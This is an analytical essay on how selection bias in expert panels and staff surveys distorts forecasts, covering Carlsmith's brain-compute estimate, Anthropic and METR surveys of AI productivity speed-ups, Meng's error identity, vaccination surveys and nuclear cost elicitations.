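Larson works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate a worm with only 302 neurons. Researchers have had a map of the worm's neural connections since 1986, yet Larson said that no model captured even half of its biological behaviour. With so much unknown, he preferred to start from the most conservative, worst-case estimate of the computing power required. But a shortage of computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to simulating the worm, so the lack of a good model is better evidence of how little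 researchers know than of a need for bigger computers.

Larson also pointed out a selection effect in the evidence. Simple models have succeeded on some parts of the nervous system, but those may be the parts that simple models suit. Carlsmith replies that easier access may explain the success, since researchers have done best with the senses and muscles, where they can see a circuit's inputs and outputs. Both explanations fit the evidence, so a panel of retina researchers could be well informed and still give a poor picture of the cortex.

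Jonas thought that computation in dendrites could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude more computing power than a model that just adds up its inputs. If cells also store information in molecules, that would change the estimate by several more orders of magnitude. He said he didn't know how to build a reasonable simulation of a neuron even with a billion transistors. But he allowed that simplified models of dendrites might be adequate, and that a piece of cortex might have several orders of magnitude more computing capacity than its task requires. He mainly stressed the uncertainty, and expected error bars of something like ten orders of magnitude.

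The two groups mostly agree about what is unknown but, as Carlsmith observes, differ over where to place the burden of proof. Meister starts from simple models that work and wants a strong reason to add detail, while Larson starts from the full biology and wants a strong reason to remove any. Consulting more experts who share Larson's view would not have produced a decisive measurement, but it might have changed which assumption Carlsmith treated as the default.

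Carlsmith's reason for betting on simplicity is fair, because a neuroscientist's choice of how to study the brain is different from a forecast of where the science will end up. De Schutter could be right that modellers should start with the details, even if most of those details turn out decades later not to matter. But the same argument makes the popularity of simple models weak evidence about the brain, because researchers also choose them for being easier to run, fit to data and understand.

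Several experts told Carlsmith that views on this question, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling, training, or wanting their own research to be important or tractable. Jonas suggested relying more on people whose research depends on getting the answer right. That would favor people who have thought carefully about the question, but it would also select people with a stake in the answer.

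### How far the range could move

If there had been more advocates of biological detail, the top of the range would have been most likely to change. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The calculation for dendrites starts with the simplest version of the estimate, one FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, and then raises it by Jonas's one to five orders of magnitude.

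| Assumption | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Neurons fire ten times per second | Top rises to 10¹⁸ |
| Each synapse costs one FLOP every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Dendrites add one to five orders of magnitude | 10¹⁴ to 10²⁰ |
| Every neuron needs a network like that of Beniaguev and colleagues | About 2 × 10²¹ |

The estimate in the last row is probably too high, even if one accepts its method. Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper limit, thought a smaller one probably existed, and released their data so others could look for it. They needed the large network only when the simulated neuron included one type of receptor. Without that receptor, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

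Changing the panel could shift several assumptions at once. Carlsmith had the vague impression that experts tend to favour either simplicity or complexity in general, so someone who expects complicated dendrites will probably expect complicated learning too. Suppose a forecaster averages the exponents of two camps, one answering 10¹⁵ and the other 10¹⁸. If the second camp's share rises from one third to two thirds, the estimate rises from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. If the second camp answers 10²¹ instead, the same change in share raises the estimate from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹. A different panel could therefore plausibly have raised a central estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, and the top of the range by three or more.

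An earlier group of experts did favour higher numbers. In 2007, participants at a workshop on whole brain emulation, or copying a brain in software, took part in an informal poll on how much detail an emulation would need. The apparent consensus lay between two levels that the organisers' report put at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, entirely above Carlsmith's range. The comparison is loose, since copying a brain may take more detail than matching its performance, and the report's estimates were very rough. Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in this group too. At least one person, the economist Robin Hanson, belonged to both groups, so a shared social circle does not always produce low numbers.

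Other parts of the estimate, such as the number of synapses and the energy cost of a spike, would have been the same whichever experts had answered Carlsmith's emails. Physics also limits how high the estimate can go. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and one calculation based on the brain's power consumption of 20 watts gives a maximum of about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this limit, and various experts were quite confident in this kind of reasoning.

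Some arguments for lower numbers would also have held with a different panel. Carlsmith imagines applying his method to a computer chip that nobody understands. The V100, a graphics chip, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip can perform only about 10¹⁴. Counting the parts of an unfamiliar machine can therefore overstate its useful computing power by a factor of 200,000. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) judges the case for numbers below the range more compelling than the case for numbers above it.

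The caveat therefore weakens the estimate more as a summary of what neuroscientists believe than as an estimate of what would suffice. The probability of under 10% for requirements above 10²¹ already allows some chance that the advocates of biological detail are right. I have the least confidence in 10¹⁷ as the top of the plausible range, because it depends so much on how many experts would call the Hodgkin–Huxley model excessive. A survey could test that by asking the same question of a random sample of neuroscientists, including those who study cells rather than build models, and reporting how many answer "I don't know".

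### From the brain to a forecast

Forecasters had used estimates of the brain's computing power long before Carlsmith. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two early writers on the future of AI, estimated when computers would have as much processing power as a brain. The usual objection is that someone also has to create the software.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, drew on his analysis for her biological anchors model, which estimates when it will be feasible to train different kinds of AI system. Training a system involves running it a great many times, so the computation needed to run it helps determine the computation needed to train it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

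In this kind of model, an error in the brain estimate carries over into the estimate of training compute. If training compute rises in proportion to the compute needed to run the system, a brain estimate that is ten times too low makes the training estimate ten times too low as well, and the forecast date too early. The proportion is also uncertain because it depends on how much training a task requires, which a panel of neuroscientists cannot determine.

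## Small staff surveys and interviews on how much AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts of AI progress also depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. If the speed-up is large, each generation of AI systems helps people build the next one sooner. The speed-up is hard to measure across a whole company, so forecasters rely heavily on researchers' reports about their own work. The groups surveyed or interviewed are often small, and their members often share an employer.

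Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much can hang on the answer. In 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model and its tests, for a model called Mythos Preview. It gave a productivity gain of four times for the company's staff. A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts the figure but works out what would follow if staff with AI really got as much done as staff without it working four times as fast:

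pace of research = (labour speed-up)⁰·⁵⁵ × (increase in computing power for experiments)⁰·⁴⁵

With four times the labour and the same computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. The forecaster attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall AI progress goes about 1.75 times as fast. With the forecaster's own rough guess of a 1.55-fold labour speed-up, overall progress goes only about 1.2 times as fast. The exponents are also uncertain. With a fourfold labour speed-up, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast if the exponent on labour were 0.3, and about 2.1 times as fast if it were 0.7.

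If the forecaster believed the fourfold figure, their median forecast for automated coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. Most of that change would come from learning that current models are more capable than the forecaster had thought.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 18 of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.5, mainly from among the 30 employees who used its programming tool, Claude Code, the most. They spent over two hours testing the model on their own work and then estimated how much it raised their productivity. The median estimate was a 100% increase, or twice the output, and the mean was 220%.

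For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people and deliberately included some from general research channels and maintenance roles. The median was again 100%, but the mean fell to 152%. The newer model is unlikely to have helped people less, so the fall is probably due more to who answered. Anthropic also links the lower figures to the change in sample.

Chance could also explain some of the fall. The answers about Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. If all sixteen people gave a figure and only one said 700%, the mean without that person would be about 115%.

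The first survey mostly left out people who seldom use Claude Code. Some of them may avoid it because it helps them little, so a panel of heavy users will probably overstate the average gain across the company. Anthropic gives a similar reason for widening the sample, which is that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But it also points out that people need a lot of experience with a model to judge what it can do. A forecaster therefore needs light users to estimate the average gain, but may learn more from heavy users about what the model can do at its best.

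Changing the panel between surveys also makes comparisons over time unreliable. Anthropic's earlier survey about Claude Sonnet 4.5 had seven respondents, and the six who gave figures had a median estimate of 25%. The jump to 100% for Opus 4.5 may reflect better models, more enthusiastic respondents or both. Similarly, one commenter on the LessWrong forum post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* divides the fourfold gain for Mythos by the 2.52-fold mean for Opus 4.6 and concludes that Mythos is 59% better for productivity. That would follow only if similar people had answered both times. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, the Mythos card used a poll of 130 people on the messaging service Slack.

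In a larger staff study, which METR says had 132 respondents, Anthropic found that employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. That gain is half the median gain reported by the heavy users, though the two groups may have had different models in mind. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, begins by asking for the respondent's name. Employees with a low opinion of the company's product might soften their answers or skip the survey, and either would raise the average.

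### Following up with five of the sixteen

The survey on Opus 4.6 also asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already possible" and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as none out of 16. Because most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, this result was Anthropic's main evidence that the model did not need the stronger safeguards reserved for systems that can do an entry-level researcher's job.

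METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrects the count to fifteen people below 50% and one unclear, because one of the five never directly answered the question. METR also objects that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a more capable model.

One-sided checking can bias a result even when everyone on the panel took part and every correction is fair. Suppose three people misread the question as harder than it is and wrongly answer no, while three others misread it as easier and wrongly answer yes. These mistakes cancel in the total. If the company then checks only the yes answers, it corrects three mistakes and leaves the other three, so the count of yes answers ends up three too low.

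The answer options were also coarse. The lowest, "unlikely", covered everything under 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. The survey's title also told staff that it concerned the safeguard decision. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who saw a clear potential for groupthink and professional and social pressure. METR, which saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, had no reason to think that these conversations put strong pressure on anyone.

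Even if the sixteen had been a random sample and had all answered no, up to a fifth of the staff could have disagreed with them, at the 95% confidence level. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and months of public use rather than on the survey. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, one of the 18 people Anthropic asked about Mythos Preview thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

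### A wider sample

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics, founders and its own staff. It found them through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), university and conference directories, the social network X, and its employees' professional contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, while the response rate was far higher among its staff and their contacts. METR acknowledges that the results plausibly suffer from significant selection bias.

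People who used AI more, or who used Claude Code or a similar tool, reported larger gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its employees adjusted their answers because they know how badly people judged their own productivity in its earlier research. They may also have adjusted too far, or AI may help less with their work. Whichever explanation is right, the estimate would be lower with more METR employees in the sample and higher with more Claude Code users.

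The wording of the question made a large difference too. METR asked separately about *speed* (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and *value* (how much more useful work a person produced). A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour may have saved days on something that was barely worth doing. The median gain was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the value question. A forecaster who used the speed figure to measure research output would overestimate it by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, even with a perfect sample and honest answers.

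METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It did not look for people who had understated theirs, so this check is also one-sided, though people can overstate a typical gain by more than they can understate it.

### Interviews with AI researchers

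Interviews give people time to explain what they mean by a speed-up. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI. He found them through recent publications, existing professional connections, and referrals from people he had found in those two ways. Three worked or had recently worked at large industrial laboratories, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one worked at a start-up.

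The eight participants disagreed widely about the next five years. Two expected AI to write code and run experiments from a researcher's description, which could automate half or more of their current work. Four expected helpful assistants but little full automation. The other two expected a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. By early 2026, the median respondent in METR's survey claimed a much larger gain in speed, though not necessarily in value.

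Owen's interviews are useful for understanding the participants' reasoning. All eight expected automation to reach coding and debugging before choosing hypotheses or interpreting results, which is fairly persuasive given that they otherwise disagreed. The number of participants in each camp is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Even if the eight had been a random sample, finding two optimists among them would be compatible with optimists making up anywhere from 3% to 65% of the field. The sample was not random, and anyone with no publications, no connection to Owen and no colleague to suggest them had little chance of being asked. It is hard to tell which way this biased the predictions. Owen's contacts may take rapid automation more seriously than most researchers do, but published researchers may also underrate it if they spend more of their time on ideas than on routine engineering.

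Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* continued this line of work with further interviews. In another study, which its author describes in the newsletter The Attack Surface, 20 of 25 interviewees ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. People who hold this view have more reason to spend an hour discussing it, so the share across the field is probably below 80%. But selection would have to be strong for a minority view to reach 80% of the sample. If 40% of researchers held the view, they would need to be six times as likely as the others to end up in the study.

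### The trial that checked the estimates

METR has compared an elicited speed-up with a measured one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial from early 2025, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. AI use was randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and more people. Negative numbers in the table mean that tasks took less time with AI.

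| Estimate | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the 2025 trial | −24% | |
| Developers' belief after the 2025 trial | −20% | |
| Measured in the 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured in the follow-up, 10 original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured in the follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

After finishing the 2025 trial, the developers still believed that AI had reduced the time their work took by a fifth, when it had increased it by about that much. Selection bias cannot explain this gap of 39 percentage points, because the same people did the work and gave the estimate. In the travel manager's sum, the sample and the field would be the same sixteen people, so the first term would be zero and the whole error would come from judgement. The measured effect is uncertain, but even if AI had increased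 the time by only 2%, the bottom of the interval, their belief would have been wrong by 22 points.

Better sampling would not have prevented that error, but sampling matters when someone applies the result to other people. The trial covered experienced programmers on large projects that they knew well, using tools that are now far out of date, so the 19% slowdown is not an estimate for AI researchers in 2026. The size of the misjudgement is not a safe correction for other surveys either. The developers overrated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, which would reduce the twofold median for Opus 4.6 to about 1.3, but nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff misjudge newer tools by the same factor, or even in the same direction.

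### The developers who would not work without AI

The follow-up began in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks. Its estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR considers them unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the sample. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

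Leaving out a few tasks of this kind can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI cuts the time by 4% on nine of them and by 90% on the tenth. The average saving is 12.6%, but if the developer keeps the tenth task out of the study, METR measures 4%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, although it notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gave equal weight to the observed effects and to assumed effects for the missing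 cases. Using assumptions chosen to favour a high estimate, it found a speed-up of about 20%, which its author does not offer as a best guess.

Enthusiasm for AI therefore biased the surveys and the experiment in opposite directions. Anthropic's 2025 survey overrepresented heavy users among its staff, which probably raised the reported gain. METR's second trial had too few heavy users, which probably lowered the measured gain. Subtracting the measured gain from the reported one would exaggerate how badly people judge their own productivity. The 2025 trial is better evidence on that point because it compared participants' beliefs with their own work.

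METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer developers refuse to take part or hold back tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but those keenest on using AI would have even more reason not to take part.

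## How large the bias can be

Carlsmith warned that his experts might lean towards low numbers, but he could not say by how much. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives a formula for the size of such an error. The formula covers only the gap between the sample's average and the field's, which is the first term in the travel manager's sum.

### Meng's identity

The formula multiplies three quantities:

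error of the sample average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that ends up in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of everyone's answers, which measures how widely they spread. ρ is the correlation, across the population, between taking part (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the answer. A negative ρ means that people with low answers are more likely to be in the sample, so the estimate comes out too low.

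The derivation is short. Call the ones and zeros R and the answers Y. The sample average is the average of R × Y over the whole population, divided by the average of R, which is f. So

error = average(RY)/f − average(Y) = [average(RY) − f × average(Y)]/f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y, which equals ρ times the standard deviation of R times σ. R is 1 for a share f of people and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing the covariance by f gives the formula.

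The derivation doesn't depend on the recruitment method, so the result holds exactly for a panel of friends as well as for a random draw. It does assume that the recorded answers match what people think. If people misread the question or slant their answers, that error is in addition to the selection bias.

### Thirty interviews in a field of 2,000

Take an invented field of 2,000 neuroscientists. Half are modellers, whose answers for the brain's computing power average 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and half are experimentalists, whose answers average 10¹⁷. On the scale of exponents the two means are 15 and 17, the overall mean is 16, and the standard deviation is 1.5. A researcher interviews 30 of them, so f is 0.015 and √((1 − f)/f) is about 8.1. If the correlation between taking part and the answer is −0.05, then

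error = −0.05 × 8.1 × 1.5 ≈ −0.6

The panel's average is 15.4 instead of 16, which makes the estimate four times too low.

A random sample would usually miss the mean too, because ρ is zero only on average. Meng shows that under random sampling the typical size of ρ is 1/√(N − 1), where N is the size of the population. For 2,000 people that is about 0.022. Multiplying 0.022 × 8.1 × 1.5 gives 0.27, the typical sampling error for 30 interviews. The biased panel's error is a little more than twice as large. Random sampling would produce an error of 0.6 or more, in either direction, about one time in forty.

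Only a lopsided panel would produce a correlation as large as 0.05, even though that is tiny by the usual standards of statistics. Meng cites another statistician who called a correlation of that size "extremely modest". The table assumes that the modellers who take part are typical of modellers and the experimentalists typical of experimentalists, so only the mix of the two groups is wrong.

| Modellers and experimentalists on the panel | Modeller's chance of taking part, relative to an experimentalist's | Correlation | Error in orders of magnitude | Estimate too low by a factor of |
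|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | Equal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 18 and 12 | 1.5 times | −0.016 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 and 10 | 2 times | −0.027 | −0.33 | 2.2 |
| 24 and 6 | 4 times | −0.049 | −0.6 | 4 |
| 30 and 0 | No experimentalists | −0.082 | −1 | 10 |

A correlation of −0.05 therefore means that modellers were about four times as likely to take part. Even a panel made up entirely of modellers would have a correlation of only −0.082. Meng derives a similar limit for questions with two possible answers. If opinion is evenly split and 1% of people respond, the correlation must lie between about −0.1 and 0.1. For a small panel from a large field, the ratio in the second column is more useful to a forecaster than the correlation, since few people can tell whether a correlation of 0.03 is large.

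A ratio of four takes a preference of about 1.3 at each of five stages. The earlier example used 1.2, which gives a ratio of 2.5 and here an error of about −0.43, a factor of 2.7. A researcher who starts with modellers and follows their recommendations could plausibly reach a ratio of four without noticing, but one who sets out to interview both camps in equal numbers would not.

Meng also expresses the effect of selection bias as an *effective sample size*, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally large error on average. For the panel of 30, it is about six. Separately, referral chains can lower precision because people linked by referrals tend to give similar answers.

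### Why more interviews do not remove it

√((1 − f)/f) shrinks as f grows, but a bigger panel reduces the bias only if the correlation stays about the same, and it usually won't if the researcher keeps recruiting in the same way. Suppose the panel grows from 30 to 120, with modellers still four times as likely to take part. It now has 96 modellers and 24 experimentalists. The square-root term has halved, but the correlation has doubled to about −0.1, so the average is still 15.4.

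Interviewing more experts does narrow the confidence interval. With 30 interviews, the usual 95% interval runs from about 14.9 to 15.9. With 120, it runs from 15.2 to 15.6. Both intervals miss the field's average of 16, and the narrower one gives readers more confidence in a wrong estimate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

With only six randomly chosen experts, the sampling error is about 0.6, which is as large as the selection bias in the example. Increasing the number of interviews from six to 30 is therefore worthwhile even if recruitment is skewed, but going from 30 to 120 mostly isn't.

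Very large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States show the same thing. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys, which asked adults whether they had received a first dose, with health authorities' counts of the doses given.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Where respondents came from | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
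|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Households whose phone number or email address the Census Bureau held | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A standing panel recruited by post from random addresses, with tablets for people who lacked internet access | 4.2 points |

The official counts may be slightly wrong. If they were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error could be from 14 to 20 points, which changes little. Although the survey collected 250,000 responses a week, its effective sample size in April was below ten. A random sample of ten people would typically miss by about 16 points, and the survey did no better. A correlation of roughly 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering was enough to cause an error this large, because the sample was such a small fraction of the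 country's 255 million adults.

Education explains part of the error. People with no schooling beyond high school made up 39% of adults but only 21% of the Facebook survey, even after weighting, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census Bureau adjusted its survey for education and race and was still off by 14 points. Something else that the survey hadn't measured must have linked vaccination to answering. Bradley and colleagues suggest political partisanship and living in the countryside. An expert panel with the right number of modellers could be biased in the same way if those who agree to take part aren't typical of modellers.

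Small size does not explain why Axios–Ipsos, the smallest survey, did well, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure. Axios–Ipsos recruited respondents more carefully, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The pattern also appears in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that a survey there with about 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination by 37% on average, while one with about 2,700 overestimated it by 14%.

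Reinhart and Tibshirani, who run the Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it overestimated vaccination, but they object to judging it by that figure alone. They point out that they designed it to detect changes and compare places, which a survey can do despite a bias if the bias stays roughly constant. They ranked the states by vaccination rate and calculated how large a random sample would have to be to rank them equally well. The sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021 and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer, far more than ten.

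Effective sample size is indeed specific to a question, not a property of the whole survey. But in this case the error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. A forecaster who asks the same experts every year may learn whether their opinion is changing, and a constant bias would do little harm to that comparison, but a forecaster who needs one number for a model gets the full error.

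### Why the answers cannot reveal the correlation

We can't calculate ρ from the interviews and subtract the error. A correlation requires two quantities that vary, and R is the same for everyone in the sample because they all took part.

The panel of 24 modellers and six experimentalists has an average of 15.4, which is 0.6 too low if the field is evenly divided but exactly right if four fifths of the field are modellers. No analysis of the 30 answers alone can determine which case holds, because the answers are the same in both. Meng argues that ρ can't be worked out from the sample alone, because anyone who could do so could put it into the formula and get the population's average without knowing anything about the people who were left out.

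Bradley and colleagues could calculate ρ only because they had the official count, which let them work out the error and divide it by the other two terms. The result includes every kind of error, not only selection, so it also reflects any false claims of vaccination by respondents. Reinhart and Tibshirani regard this as a serious limitation, and Bradley and colleagues accept that ρ then becomes a general index of data quality rather than a true correlation.

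There is no official count of what neuroscientists believe about the brain's computing power, so measuring a panel's selection bias requires finding out what those outside the panel believe. Knowing the true figure wouldn't be enough, because the panel's error also includes the field's own error.

A membership list helps a little. If it shows that the field is evenly divided, the researcher can see that a sample of 24 modellers and six experimentalists is unbalanced, and can give the experimentalists more weight. But suppose the modellers who agreed to talk average 14.7, while all modellers average 15. Restoring the balance between the camps would still leave the estimate 0.15 too low, and the researcher couldn't detect this error from the list. The main statistical remedies (weights, selection models and bounds) all need outside information or an assumption in its place.

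Meng suggests using the correlation from similar studies. He compared the vote count in the 2016 US presidential election with a large survey taken beforehand and found a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to the survey. With that correlation, a sample of 2.3 million voters, 1% of those eligible, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. He proposes using the 2016 figures as a starting guess for the next election.

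A correction learned from past surveys could go wrong if people's reasons for answering change. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination figures for people aged 18 to 59. It found that seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 underestimated vaccination, while most of those that began later overestimated it. A correction learned from the early surveys would therefore have made most of the later ones worse. Expert elicitation has even less data from which to learn a correction, because there are few questions on which anyone knows both what a panel said and what its whole field believed.

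A forecaster can still try several values for the imbalance and see how much the result changes. In the invented field, a modest imbalance of two to one changes the result by a factor of about two, and an extreme one changes it by a factor of ten. If the decision would be the same in both cases, it doesn't matter much which value is right.

### From orders of magnitude to years

The simplest kind of forecast built on a brain estimate takes the computing power that training an AI system will require, compares it with what is available today, and divides the distance by the yearly growth. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back in 2026 at Cotra's forecast, describes her method in much the same way. If the distance is wrong, the date is wrong by

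error in years = error in orders of magnitude ÷ growth in orders of magnitude per year

Computing power that doubles every two years grows by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, so an error of 0.6 orders of magnitude shifts the forecast date by four years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and at that rate the same error shifts the date by about ten months. Because the panel's number is too low, the forecast date is earlier by that amount than the date the field's average opinion would give.

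The table adds other growth rates and an error of two orders of magnitude, which is the most that a different panel might plausibly have shifted Carlsmith's central estimate.

| What grows | Growth per year | Error of 0.6 | Error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power that doubles every two years | 1.41 times | 4.0 years | 13.3 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, as estimated by Epoch AI | 1.49 times | 3.5 years | 11.5 years |
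| Computing power and better algorithms combined, as Cotra assumed | 3.6 times | 1.1 years | 3.6 years |
| Computing power for leading training runs, as estimated by Epoch AI | 5 times | 0.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Computing power and better algorithms combined, as measured since | 10.7 times | 0.6 years | 1.9 years |

The right row depends on what the forecaster expects companies to do. Chip performance per dollar is the right measure if budgets stay flat. The faster rates apply only if spending keeps rising, or algorithms keep improving, until companies can reach the required amount.

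All these figures assume that the computing power needed for training rises in proportion to the number the experts gave. Whether it does depends on the model. Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's forecast describes her six ways of estimating the training requirement. One multiplies the brain's computing power by the length of a childhood and early adulthood, which is 32 years, or about a billion seconds. With that method, the training requirement is exactly proportional to the experts' number, before any later adjustments.

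Cotra put 65% of her weight on three estimates based on neural networks, which can magnify an error in the brain estimate. A higher brain estimate implies a network with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which needs more training data. If the data rose in proportion to the number of parameters, the training requirement would rise with the square of the brain estimate. An error of 0.6 would become 1.2, and every figure in the table would double.

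Another of Cotra's estimates does not rely on the human brain. It adds up the computation done by the nervous systems of all our evolutionary ancestors, treating the average ancestor as about as powerful as a nematode worm. A skewed panel of neuroscientists asked about the human brain would not affect it. Cotra gave this estimate 10% of the weight and set aside another 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low. The elicited number therefore affects about 80% of her forecast for the training requirement. If nothing amplifies an error in that number, the error moves the final date by less than a simple division suggests.

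Growth rates are also uncertain. Epoch AI calculates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and leading developers may reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and an error of 0.6 would equal 13 months of growth instead of ten. Epoch AI also expects that the top companies could soon be using so much of the world's AI computing power that their share can't keep rising, and their computing power can't grow much faster than chip production.

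In Cotra's forecast, the growth rate mattered more than any plausible bias in an expert panel would have. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the distance the forecast had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering it takes nearly 22 years at the 3.6-fold annual growth she assumed, but under 12 at the 10.7-fold annual growth measured since. A panel would have had to be wrong by about 5.5 orders of magnitude to move the date by the same ten years at her assumed growth rate.

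## Comparing groups of experts

A panel's own answers can't reveal how far it differs from its field. Researchers who suspect selection bias therefore usually compare groups of experts who have different employers or came to the study by different routes. If the groups disagree, changing the mix changes the estimate, as with the safety researchers and academics in Field's survey. For two groups, the effect is easy to calculate:

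shift in the panel's average = change in one group's share × gap between the groups

The simplest method is to compare the groups' medians. This can mislead if the groups differ in other ways, for instance if engineers and academics were estimating the cost of different types of power plant. A regression can allow for such differences. It gives each group an *indicator*, a variable that is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The indicator's coefficient estimates how far the group's answers differ from those of a baseline group when the other variables in the regression are equal.

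### Nuclear power

Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, pooled answers from 67 experts in three studies. Harvard University surveyed 25 experts in the United States online, Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei (an Italian research institute) surveyed 30 in Europe online, and Carnegie Mellon University gave 12 a paper questionnaire at a meeting. The experts gave low, middle and high estimates of the cost of building a reactor in 2030, excluding interest. Most gave estimates for more than one type of reactor or level of government research funding, which produced 393 middle estimates ranging from $506 to $14,156 per kilowatt.

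The main regression has this form:

ln(cost) = constant + b × ln(research funding) + c₁ × public + c₂ × industry + c₃ × US + reactor type + error

Academics and Europeans are the baseline groups. Because the equation uses logarithms, the coefficient of 0.312 for industry means that industry experts expected costs e^0.312 (about 1.37) times as high as academics did.

| Comparison | Coefficient | Difference in expected cost |
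|---|---|---|
| Public institutions, compared with academics | 0.141 | 15% higher |
| Industry, compared with academics | 0.312 | 37% higher |
| US experts, compared with Europeans | −0.220 | 20% lower |

Anadón and colleagues read the coefficients directly as percentages, a common approximation, and so report 14%, 32% and 22%.

Public institutions supplied 45% of the estimates, academics 28% and industry 27%. With these coefficients, a panel of only academics would have put the cost about 14% below the average for that mix, and a panel of only industry experts about 18% above it. These differences are small compared with the orders of magnitude in the brain estimate, but they could determine whether a reactor looks worth building.

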